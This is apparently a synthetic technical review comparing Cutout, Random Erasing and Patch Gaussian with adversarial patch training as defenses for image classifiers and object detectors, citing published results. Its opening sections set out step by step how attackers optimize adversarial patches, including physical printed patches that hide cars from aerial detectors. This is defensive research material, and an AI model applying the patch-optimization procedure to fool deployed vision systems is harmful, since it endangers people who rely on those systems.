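# Random occlusion augmentation (Cutout, Random Erasing, Patch Gaussian) as a low-cost defense against adversarial patches

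## Adversarial patches and the two ways of training against them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, or a printed sticker in front of a camera, whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a computer vision model make mistakes. The model may be an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. Much of the research on attacks against these models concerns changes that are spread over every pixel and too small for a person to notice. A patch changes only a small part of the image, but it can change those pixels by any amount, is plainly visible, and can be printed and attached to a real object.

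Developers can prepare a model for adversarial patches by changing its training images. Adversarial patch training adds patches that are optimized against the model as it trains. Random occlusion is much simpler. It alters a randomly placed part of a training image without optimizing the new content. Cutout fills the area with a constant colour, Random Erasing often fills it with random values, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to it. Random occlusion adds almost no computation to training, which is the main reason to ask whether it works as a defense.

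### What a patch does to an image

The best-known demonstration is by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a small printed sticker to the table, VGG16 labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the sticker was not a picture of a toaster. Other groups have put stickers on a stop sign, which a classifier then labelled as a speed limit sign, and patterns on eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested defenses against digital versions of both. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patches of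 roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs, to prevent a detector from finding the cars in aerial images.

One formula describes all of these in digital form:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original image, an array of pixel values between 0 and 1. The mask m has the same size as the image and equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The array d holds the content of the patch, and * multiplies two arrays position by position. The patched image x' keeps the original pixel wherever m is 0 and takes the value from d wherever m is 1.

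In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) use this formula on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photos in ten classes. Their patch is 8 by 8 pixels, so m equals 1 at 64 of 1,024 positions (6.25% of the image), and the attacker controls 192 numbers across the three colour channels. They keep the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels, because a patch there could cause an error just by hiding the object.

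The same formula also describes random occlusion. Only the origin of d differs.

### How an attacker optimizes a patch

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting d. The procedure in Rao and colleagues runs as follows:

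1. Choose a place for the patch and fill it with random values.
2. Run the patched image through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch. For each value in the patch, this tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip anything that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
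5. Go back to step 2. At the end, keep the patch that gave the highest loss.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is called an iteration. The search can get stuck on a weak patch, so the attacker usually runs it several times from new random values, and each new start is called a restart. Rao and colleagues also try shifting the patch by two pixels after each iteration and keep the shift if the loss rises. Wu and colleagues choose the location first by sliding a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then optimize the patch's content there.

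A model's measured robustness depends heavily on how many iterations and restarts the attack uses. Classifiers are usually judged by robust error, the share of test images that the model misclassifies either before or after the attack. Clean error is the share of unattacked test images that it misclassifies. Lower is better for both, and some papers report the complements, robust accuracy and clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues tested a model trained on optimized patches at random places. Against an attack with 3 restarts, its robust error was 16.4% at 10 iterations, 16.8% at 50, 18.1% at 100 and 57.2% at 1,000. Raising the restarts to 30 at 100 iterations increased it to 33.0%. Measured robust error is a lower bound because it counts only the errors that the attack found.

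The procedure above is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. For a targeted patch, such as the toaster sticker, the attacker picks a label and adjusts the patch's values to raise the probability the model gives that label. Attacks on detectors need a different objective. Woo and Lee lower the objectness score, which is the detector's estimate that a box contains an object. They add a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. They also vary the patch's size, angle and brightness at random during the optimization so that it still works when seen through a real camera.

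### Which image, and which model

The patch in the numbered steps is made for a single image, while a universal patch has to work on many. Brown and colleagues made a universal patch by pasting the same patch onto a variety of images, with random position, scale and rotation each time, and optimizing its average effect. An attacker who prints a sticker needs a universal patch because they can't know in advance exactly what the camera will record. Image-specific patches are stronger, so testers use them to look for the worst case. Rao and colleagues made universal patches that pushed images towards one chosen class, which gave a normally trained CIFAR-10 model a robust error of 74.8%. Their image-specific attack gave the same kind of model a robust error of 100%.

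The attacker's knowledge of the model matters at least as much. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes the patch against the defended model itself, with access to its weights. A transferred patch is optimized against a different model and may not work on this one. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of transferred patches. It contains ten universal patches, optimized jointly against three classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, and then tested on 127 models. ResNet18 and GoogLeNet both have a clean accuracy of 69.7%. The patches reduced it to 28.9% on ResNet18, one of the three classifiers they were optimized against, and to 46.9% on GoogLeNet, which was not one of the three. The gap is in the expected direction, though the networks' different designs may explain part of it.

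A transferred patch is a realistic threat, arguably the most realistic one, since few attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool. But it is a weak test of a defense, because its failure doesn't show that other patches would also fail. Pintor and colleagues say that their benchmark gives a quick approximation and that attacking the target model directly is more accurate.

### The two recipes

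For each training image, the two methods differ in a single step.

| Step | Random occlusion | Adversarial patch training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a place | Pick one at random | Pick one at random, or search for a damaging one |
| Fill it | Insert a constant colour, random values or added noise | Start from random values, then run gradient steps against the model as it stands now |
| Train | Update the weights on the covered image and its true label | Update the weights on the patched image and its true label |

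Let L(x', y; w) be the loss of a model with weights w on the patched image x' with true label y. Random occlusion minimizes, over w, the average of L over randomly drawn m and d. Adversarial patch training minimizes the average of the maximum of L over d, and sometimes over m as well. The two methods differ only in this inner maximum, which accounts for the extra compute because every gradient step in the maximization needs another pass through the network.

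In practice nobody solves the inner maximum exactly. Rao and colleagues approximate it with 25 iterations and a single start for each image. Each batch needs new patches because the weights have changed since the last one and an old patch may no longer work. Half of each batch stays unpatched so that the model keeps its accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained model had a clean error of 9.7%, while the models trained on optimized patches with movable locations had 8.7% and 8.8%. A model trained on randomly placed squares of random values, a form of random occlusion, had 9.1%. Neither method raised clean error here, so the choice between them depends on robust error.

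Adversarial training is harder for object detectors because one image may contain many objects, each of which could carry a patch, so the computation needed to search for good patch locations grows with the number of objects. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this search by picking a random location inside each object's box, cutting the patch there into small tiles, and keeping the half of the tiles with the largest gradients. They also change every pixel of the image by at most 4/255.

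Adversarial training can be unstable, which is another reason besides compute to prefer random content. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect a car detector for a fixed street camera and had 780 labelled training images. Adversarial training on this small set was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. They instead put patches of uniformly random pixels in the middle of each labelled car, with new pixels in every pass over the data. Their full method also blacks out the background of the training images, so any gain from it can't be attributed to random patches alone.

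### Measuring attacks on detectors

A detector has no single right or wrong answer per image, so robust error does not carry over directly. Three other measures are common.

Confidence is the score the detector assigns to a box. Wang and colleagues average it over all the real cars in the test images. Users normally set a threshold, often 0.50, and ignore boxes that score below it.

Average precision measures a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision tends to drop. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and higher is better. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. For AP50, the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover.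 Mean average precision, which *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports for seven detectors, also averages over overlap thresholds.

Average confidence and average precision can give very different results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on their street images with simulated weather and no patches. Its average confidence on real cars was 0.96 without an attack, 0.36 with a transferred patch and 0.14 with an adaptive one. Its average precision in the same three tests was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.95. Average precision stayed high because it depends on how the boxes rank, and even at 0.14 the cars scored above nearly everything else in the picture. A traffic system with a threshold of 0.50 would still miss most of them.

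Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal, so rates from two papers are comparable only if the attacks had the same goal. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, distinguish hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there. For classifiers, Pintor and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model assigns the image to the patch's target class. One model in their benchmark, trained against small changes to every pixel, assigned only 0.5% of patched images to the target class, but its accuracy still fell from 62.5% to 49.5%.

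### The benefit to be matched

Adversarial patch training clearly helps classifiers. The strongest attack in Rao and colleagues optimizes both the content and the location of the patch. Under this attack, a normally trained model had a robust error of 100% on CIFAR-10, while the best model with adversarial patch training had 45.1%. On a set of German traffic signs, the figures were 98.8% and 10.4%.

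The results for detectors are more mixed. Li and colleagues raised the AP50 of a person detector under an adaptive patch attack from 37.3 to 77.6, but training on square optimized patches alone reached only 35.4, slightly worse than no defense. Most of the gain came after they added the small changes to the whole image. Adversarial patch training is therefore not a fixed standard that works everywhere.

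On CIFAR-10, training on optimized patches can reduce robust error by about 55 percentage points. How much of that reduction does a model get from training on unoptimized patches?

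## How Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian work, and what they improve without an attacker

Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian were developed to help classifiers make fewer mistakes on ordinary photos, cope with partly hidden objects or tolerate noise. None of the original papers tested its method on adversarial patches, so anyone who uses these methods as a defense is using settings tuned for other purposes.

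### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, proposed the simplest method. They alter every training image as follows, with a new position in each pass over the data:

1. Pick one pixel of the image at random.
2. Centre a square of fixed size on that pixel.
3. Set everything inside the square to zero and keep the label.

DeVries and Taylor first shift the pixel values so that the dataset's average is about zero, which gives the square a neutral colour. The main parameter is the size of the square, which they chose by testing many sizes on a held-out tenth of the training images. Accuracy rose with size up to an optimum and then fell, eventually below that of a model trained without Cutout. The best size was 16 by 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 by 8 for CIFAR-100, which has equally small photos but 100 classes. They think the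 square has to be smaller when there are more classes because fine details then matter more.

Cutout can centre its square on any pixel, so the square may extend past the image border. A 16 by 16 square covers 25% of a CIFAR-10 image when it lies fully inside, about 6% when its centre falls in a corner, and 19% on average. DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square extend past the border was critical to good performance. They attribute this to the model needing some training images that are mostly visible. Keeping the square inside the border but applying it to only half of the images worked about as well.

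The first version of Cutout recorded which part of each image had activated the network most strongly and covered that part in the next pass through the training data, which often hid a head, a leg or a wheel. Covering random squares worked equally well, so the final version does that instead. This comparison only measured accuracy on ordinary images, though. The worst-case placement of masks does matter for defenses that also mask the image at test time.

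The main processor can apply the squares while it loads the data, so they don't slow down the graphics processor that trains the network.

### Random Erasing

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, published a similar idea in the same month, with more randomness in it. Their procedure for classifiers is:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the image unchanged and stop.
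2. Otherwise draw an area between 2% and 40% of the image, and a ratio of height to width between 0.3 and 3.33.
3. Draw a position for the rectangle's top left corner. If the rectangle does not fit inside the image, go back to step 2.
4. Fill the rectangle, normally with a random value from 0 to 255 for each pixel, and keep the label.

Step 3 makes the rectangles in the training images smaller on average than the range in step 2 suggests, because larger rectangles are less likely to fit. A square that covers 2% of the image fits about 74% of the time, while one that covers 40% fits about 14% of the time.

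By default, Random Erasing produces random-noise patches, the same kind of training example that Rao and colleagues used for their random baseline. Zhong and colleagues also tried constant fills on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Clean error was 5.17% without erasing, 4.31% with random values, 4.35% with the average colour, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white. The difference between random values and the average colour is within the variation between runs.

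It matters that the covered pixels are adjacent. When Zhong and colleagues scattered the same amount of noise over single pixels, clean error rose to 6.52%, well above the error without noise. A network can usually guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a larger missing part such as a wheel.

Training data for object detectors include a box around each object, so Zhong and colleagues could erase a rectangle anywhere in the image, inside each object's box, or both. For detection, they limited the erased area to 20%.

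### Patch Gaussian

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, wanted to combine Cutout with an older method that adds Gaussian noise, which is random values from a bell curve, to the whole image. In their experiments, Cutout improved accuracy on clean images but not on noisy ones, and noise over the whole image did the opposite. Patch Gaussian adds the noise only inside a square:

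1. Pick a random centre, as in Cutout, and allow the square to hang over the border.
2. Draw a noise level σ (the standard deviation of the noise) uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
3. Add noise of that level to every pixel in the square, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

In Patch Gaussian, the content d in the formula x' = (1 − m) * x + m * d is the original image plus noise, so part of the object can remain visible. The noise level σ is drawn uniformly, usually up to a maximum of 1.0. At that maximum, σ equals the full range of pixel values and the noise hides nearly everything, but in one image out of ten σ is below 0.1 and the object remains easy to recognize. Cutout and Random Erasing are closer to an adversarial patch because they replace the pixels completely.

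Patch Gaussian works best with large squares. On CIFAR-10, the best side length was about 25 of 32 pixels, which covers roughly 40% of the image on average because part of the square often falls outside it. On ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, Lopes and colleagues drew the side length at random up to 250 pixels for one network and fixed it at 350 for a larger one, so the square often covered most of the image. With a very large square, Patch Gaussian becomes ordinary noise over the whole image, and with a very high σ it resembles Cutout.

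They chose these settings by accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, subject to a minimum accuracy on clean images, and did not use patch robustness as a criterion.

### Pasting in part of another image

Two related methods from 2019 fill the rectangle with real image content. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) argued that blank and noisy squares waste training pixels, so they pasted in a rectangle cut from the same position in a second training image. The rectangle covers a random share of the image, from 0 to 100%, and the label changes in proportion. If part of a cat photo fills 40% of a dog photo, the new label is 60% dog and 40% cat.

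Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019), in *Patch augmentation*, mix the labels in the same way but paste the rectangle at a new random position. In their best runs, they altered 90% of the images and used rectangles with sides 30% to 80% as long as the image's.

The mixed label changes what the model learns. The correct label never depends on the covered area in Cutout or Random Erasing, but CutMix trains the model to give pasted content a share of its prediction proportional to its area. This is an odd way to train a model that should ignore a toaster sticker altogether, although under this rule a small sticker should get only a small share.

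| Method | What replaces the pixels | Does the original survive underneath? | Size | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | A constant, the dataset's average colour | No | Fixed square: 16 × 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, 8 × 8 on CIFAR-100 | Unchanged |
| Random Erasing | Random values, or a constant | No | Rectangle covering 2–40% of the image, on half of the images | Unchanged |
| Patch Gaussian | The original plus Gaussian noise | Partly, depending on σ | Square with a side of about 25 pixels on CIFAR-10, up to 250 or 350 on ImageNet | Unchanged |
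| CutMix | The same region of another training image | No | Rectangle covering 0–100% of the image | Mixed by area |
| Patch augmentation | A random region of another training image | No | Rectangle with sides of 30–80% of the image's side | Mixed by area |

### Clean error

Three of the papers report CIFAR-10 results for a 28-layer wide residual network, so the results are roughly comparable. Cutout lowered clean error from 3.87% to 3.08%, Random Erasing from 3.80% to 3.08%, and Patch Gaussian from 3.8% to 3.4%. In the best models that DeVries and Taylor trained, Cutout lowered error from 2.86% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.85% to 15.20% on CIFAR-100, setting records on both datasets in 2017.

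The gains were larger when training images were scarce. On STL-10, where DeVries and Taylor had only 5,000 labelled images, Cutout reduced clean error from 23.48% to 20.77%. Random Erasing also lowers error when added to the standard random flips and crops, but it can't replace them. Zhong and colleagues measured error rates of 11.31% with no augmentation, 10.13% with erasing alone, 6.33% with cropping alone, 5.17% with flips and crops, and 4.31% with all three.

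Cutout does not always help. When Yun and colleagues added it to a very strong CIFAR-100 network, the error rose from 16.45% to 16.53%. On ImageNet, Cutout lowered their error from 23.68% to 22.93%, but Lopes and colleagues saw a slight increase, from 23.6% to 23.8%, with the same type of network. Training length probably explains the difference between the ImageNet results. Yun and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the data because they had found that Cutout and similar methods need longer training, while Lopes and colleagues trained for 90.

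CutMix had lower error than Cutout in these tests, at 14.47% on CIFAR-100 and 21.40% on ImageNet. Most of the CIFAR-100 gain depended on the mixed labels. When Yun and colleagues labeled each mixed image only with the class that covered the larger area, the error rose to 15.89%.

The results for patch augmentation look much more impressive but deserve more caution, because the baseline used no augmentation. Bloice and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 20-layer network from 80.86% to 89.33%, but Zhong and colleagues reached 92.8% with a 20-layer network of the same family using only flipping and cropping.

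Erasing also improves object detectors, at least when it is part of their own training. On a standard detection benchmark, Zhong and colleagues raised mean average precision from 69.1 to 70.5 by erasing anywhere in the image, to 71.0 by erasing inside object boxes and to 71.5 by doing both. In tests by Yun and colleagues, starting a detector from a classifier trained with Cutout had almost no effect, with one detector gaining 0.1 points and the other losing 0.6.

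A lower clean error also lowers robust error slightly. On CIFAR-10 the reduction is less than one percentage point, far smaller than the gain from adversarial patch training.

### Partly hidden objects

Occlusion was the main motivation for Cutout, but DeVries and Taylor did not test their models on occluded images. Zhong and colleagues tested Random Erasing by covering part of each CIFAR-10 test image with a rectangle of random values and gradually increasing its size. With half of the image covered, the model trained with Random Erasing had an error of 56.36%, compared with 75.04% for the ordinary model.

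This is a large gain, but the test favours the method because the test rectangles had the same random fill and range of shapes as the training rectangles, and only the largest exceeded the sizes seen in training. Yun and colleagues provide some evidence that the benefit extends further. When they set either the centre of ImageNet images or everything around it to zero, Cutout and CutMix both clearly reduced error, and CutMix was nearly as good as Cutout even though its training images contained no blank areas.

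More recent results for simple masks are similar. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark of augmentation methods for identifying people by their veins, includes a test in which random squares hide up to half of the image. Models trained with Cutout or CutMix remained stable, while those trained with most other methods deteriorated quickly. *CA-Cut* (2025) studies robots that drive between rows of crops, where leaves often block the camera. Cutout reduced the error in locating the rows, and steering the masks towards the rows reduced it further. The number of very large errors fell from 22 with Cutout to 11 with the steered masks.

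*MergeMix* (2025) offers some evidence on how much of this is specific to occlusion. It reports ImageNet accuracy at ten levels of occlusion for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small tiles and relates every tile to every other.

| Share of image occluded | Plain training | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.5% | 80.2% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 67.9% | 72.9% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 64.6% |
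| 90% | 34.1% | 39.7% |

The CutMix model is four to six points more accurate than the plain model at every level, including the first, so the two decline at about the same rate. The plain transformer tolerates occlusion well, losing fewer than eight points when half of the image is gone. The convolutional network that Zhong and colleagues tested, which builds up its view of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, lost about 70 points.

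van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, looked at larger and newer models. CLIP models learn from images paired with text and can classify images without further training. The researchers covered images of 18 types of vehicle with grey, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and averaged the accuracy over all levels as a share of the accuracy on uncovered images. For one of the better models, this score was 79% when the cover consisted of large areas or blocks and 61% when it consisted of fine streaks and dots that imitated rain and snow. Large covered areas are the easier case. An adversarial patch is also one connected area, and usually a small one, so the damage it does must come mostly from its content.

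Fine-tuning can also reduce tolerance of occlusion. When van Woerden and colleagues trained only a new final layer on their vehicle images, accuracy without occlusion rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the score under simulated snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. When they retrained the whole network, the snow score fell only to 44.5%. They did not use random occlusion in either training run, but recommend it for future work.

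The content of the cover matters in natural images too. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, fine-tuned DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, to distinguish 196 types of car, then covered up to 90% of the image with plain grey or with cutouts of foliage, smoke and rubble. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy far more than the same amount of grey. According to the model's attention maps, this was because foliage and rubble often drew its attention to the cover itself, while under grey cover it still relied on the visible parts of the car.

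Gijzen and colleagues trained models with random grey masks and, at test time, located the occluder and painted it grey too. They also chose among models trained for different amounts of occlusion. Averaged over all occlusion levels, the full method scored 23.7 points more than fine-tuning on unoccluded images. Training with foliage as the occluder, without painting anything over at test time, scored only about 5 points more than that baseline. Natural textures like foliage distract the model even though, unlike adversarial patches, they aren't optimized to do so.

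Grey is not always the least harmful colour for an occluder. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), older convolutional networks did worst with neutral-coloured occluders and best with colours taken from the scene. Most of the transformers showed the reverse pattern, as humans did, though the effect was small. Real occlusion is also harder than most synthetic tests. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), which uses real photos as well as artificial masks, found that models do much worse than humans when an object is visible only through gaps in a fence or leaves.

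### Noise, blur and weather

Of the three methods, only Patch Gaussian was designed mainly for corrupted images. Lopes and colleagues tested it on the Common Corruptions benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Results are usually summarized as mean corruption error, which divides the model's error on each corruption by that of a reference model and averages the results. A score of 1.00 means no improvement over the reference, and lower is better. In the table, the reference is the same network trained with only flips and crops.

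| Training | CIFAR-10 clean error | CIFAR-10 corruption error | ImageNet clean error | ImageNet corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 3.8% | 1.00 | 23.6% | 1.00 |
| Cutout | 3.0% | 1.00 | 23.8% | 1.01 |
| Noise on the whole image | 5.9% | 0.89 | 24.4% | 0.90 |
| Patch Gaussian | 3.4% | 0.80 | 24.0% | 0.87 |

Cutout made practically no difference to the error on corrupted images here. Its results also varied a good deal, with a CIFAR-10 corruption error of 1.27 for a 12 by 12 square instead of the table's 16 by 16, and 0.91 for a different network. Patch Gaussian was better than plain training in every comparison.

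Patch Gaussian trains models on noise, which should help them on noisy images, so Lopes and colleagues also computed the score without the noise corruptions. It was 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet, so most of the ImageNet gain came from noise. For an object detector, Patch Gaussian increased mean average precision from 33.2 to 34.2 on clean images and from 11.6 to 26.1 on noisy ones.

Lopes and colleagues also examined which kinds of detail the networks use. Training with noise on the whole image makes a network ignore fine detail, which protects it from noise but lowers its accuracy. Cutout encourages the network to use fine detail, which leaves it sensitive to disturbances there. Patch Gaussian falls between the two, probably because each image contains both a noisy and a clean region. The study explicitly excluded worst-case attacks, so its results apply only to random damage.

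### The early claims of adversarial robustness

The two methods that paste in real image content came with claims about attacks. Both papers tested them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the oldest attacks on neural networks:

x' = x + ε * sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole image. The attacker computes g once and changes every pixel value once, by the same small amount ε.

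Yun and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with full knowledge of their weights. The ordinary model kept an accuracy of 8.2%, the Cutout model 11.5% and the CutMix model 31.0%. A model trained with Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels without covering anything, kept 24.4%. Because Mixup gained 16.2 points over the ordinary model and Cutout only 3.3, the improvement seems to come mainly from mixing images and labels, which Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian do not do.

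Bloice and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 test images. At ε = 0.001, accuracy was 64.3% without patch augmentation and 72.5% with it. At ε = 0.03, it was 13.8% and 20.1%. The augmented model was already 6.0 points more accurate without an attack, so most of these gains of 8.2 and 6.3 points may reflect better ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. The attack at ε = 0.001 is also very weak, because on a scale from 0 to 1 it changes each value by about a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

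A single step is a weak test even for attacks that spread over the whole image. The gradient describes the loss only close to the image, so if the loss curves, one full step can miss errors that several smaller steps would find. On vein images, *AGVBench* reports that plain training gave 40.93% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, and 30.45% under projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps. MixUp gave 18.80% and 4.87%. It was worse than plain training under both attacks, the opposite of the ImageNet result, and its accuracy fell by about three quarters when the attacker took more steps. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Bloice and colleagues tried an attack with repeated steps, so it is unclear how much of their gains would remain.

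The gap between FGSM and an optimized patch is even wider. On a CIFAR-10 image, FGSM with ε = 0.03 changes all 3,072 values by 0.03 each, so the straight-line distance between the original and altered images is about 1.7. An 8 by 8 patch changes only 192 values, but it can move each by at least 0.5, so the maximum distance is between 7 and 14, depending on the original pixels. The patch attacker also improves those values over hundreds of steps. A model can learn to tolerate faint changes everywhere and still give far too much weight to one small region, as one model in the ImageNet-Patch benchmark did.

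## Why random patches make weaker training examples than optimized ones

Training with random occlusion minimizes a model's average loss over random places m and contents d, while adversarial patch training minimizes the maximum loss over them. The maximum is never below the average, so a model with a low loss on the worst patch also has a low average loss. But a model with a low average loss can still have a high loss on the worst patch, because a damaging patch that random sampling would produce once in a billion draws has almost no weight in the average. An attacker searches for such patches.

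*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compared random changes with optimized attacks on whole CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, random changes | Accuracy, optimized changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| With random changes | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% |
| With the worst of several random changes | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% |
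| With optimized changes | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Training on random changes did not protect against the attack. For 88.55% of the test images, the model in the third row was right under at least 99% of the random changes, but optimized changes of the same size made it fail on more than 99% of the images.

Robey and colleagues designed this third kind of training as a compromise. They consider worst-case training too conservative because it sacrifices accuracy to guard against rare events. In their analysis of a simple two-class problem, protecting against nearly all random changes reduces clean accuracy very little when the input has many dimensions, but the accuracy lost by protecting against every change does not shrink as dimensions are added. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, also argue for a sliding scale between average-case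 and worst-case robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) again argues for a compromise.

The argument makes sense for rain or sensor noise, which nobody aims at the model, but it is much weaker for patches, because an attacker seeks out the rare events. Rao and colleagues also found no loss of clean accuracy when they trained on optimized patches. They suggest that patched images are so different from ordinary ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with performance on ordinary images.

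### Hiding evidence and planting false evidence

A patch can hide part of the object, and it can plant false evidence for another class. A linear model is the easiest place to see the two effects separately. Suppose a classifier computes a score

s = b + Σ wᵢ xᵢ

where the sum runs over all pixel values xᵢ. The values run from −0.5 to 0.5, with mid-grey at 0, and the classifier is right when s is positive. A patch replaces xᵢ with dᵢ inside a square, so it changes the score by

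change in s = − Σ wᵢ xᵢ + Σ wᵢ dᵢ

with both sums taken over the square only. The sum with xᵢ is the evidence that the patch hides. The sum with dᵢ is the evidence that it plants.

Cutout fills its square with the average colour, which is close to grey, so every dᵢ is about 0 and the planted evidence disappears from the formula. Cutout trains the model on millions of images with some evidence missing and none with false evidence added. The model can learn to use evidence from the whole object, so that it still recognizes a dog when the head is covered. But nothing in its training penalizes it for giving a small, striking region too much influence.

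An adversarial patch does most of its damage by adding features that suggest the wrong class. The toaster sticker, for example, fooled the classifier while lying on the table with the banana still in view.

Random Erasing with random values does add some evidence, since its dᵢ are not zero. Wang and colleagues, who put random-noise patches on cars, expect the model to learn that the mere presence of a patch on a car means nothing, so that only an adversarial pattern printed on the patch could still fool it. That is a reasonable aim when the training data contain no cars with patches on them. But the attacker optimizes that pattern, so the main vulnerability remains.

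### A worked example

To estimate how much false evidence a random patch adds, consider an 8 by 8 colour patch, which has 192 values, and suppose that the weights on those values all have the same magnitude a, some positive and some negative.

If each dᵢ is drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, its standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.29. The planted evidence is a sum of 192 independent terms whose positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so its standard deviation is a × √(192/12) = 4a.

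An attacker sets each dᵢ to −0.5 where the weight is positive and to 0.5 where it is negative. Every term then lowers the score, for a total drop of 192 × 0.5 × a = 96a. This is 24 times the standard deviation of the score change from a random patch.

The difference matters because a model learns mainly from examples it gets wrong or nearly wrong. Suppose a = 0.1 and an image scores 4 when the square is grey. With the usual logistic formula, which turns a score into a probability, the three kinds of patch compare as follows.

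| Content of the square | Score | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Random values | 4.0, give or take 0.4 | about 98% | 0.020 on average |
| Optimized | −5.6 | 0.4% | 5.6 |

The random patch is hardly more difficult for the model than the grey one. The optimized patch has a loss nearly 300 times as high and produces a weight update about 50 times as large, because in logistic regression the size of the update is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong answer.

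Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the same explanation for small changes to the whole image. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so it often leaves a training example no harder than before and sometimes makes it easier. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hardest examples among all the noisy ones. Similarly, *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) argues that randomly distorted handwritten digits are inefficient training data because a good model already classifies the vast majority of them correctly.

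Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the control experiment on MNIST handwritten digits. They allowed changes of up to 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 and attacked each network with one gradient step. An ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4%. Training with uniform random noise of the same maximum size gave 90.4%, and training with random changes of exactly +0.25 or −0.25 gave 86.2%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though it would probably be higher under a stronger attack. A stronger attack could only raise the error rates of the noise-trained networks, so it would not change the finding that noise gave little protection.

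Drawing more random patches does not help much either. If a trainer draws 25 random patches for each image and keeps the most damaging one, the score typically drops by about 8a. Over 200 passes through 50,000 training images, the model sees ten million images. Even if each one carried a random patch, the most damaging patch would lower the score by about 21a, less than a quarter of the drop an attacker achieves. Against a linear model, an attacker who knows the gradient can achieve that drop in one step.

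The gap between random and optimized patches grows with patch size. If a patch has k pixel values, the best content lies √(3k) standard deviations from the average random content. A 50 by 50 patch covering about 5% of an ImageNet photo has 7,500 values (50 × 50 × 3 color channels), so the distance is 150 standard deviations.

The example also shows why a small patch can be as dangerous as a faint change everywhere. If the weight on every value in the CIFAR-10 image has size a, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 shifts the score by about 96a, the same amount as the patch.

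### What the example leaves out

The gap is widest when all the weights are equal. If a single weight under the patch dominated the rest, the best content would be only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and random patches would often come close to it. Real models fall between these two cases.

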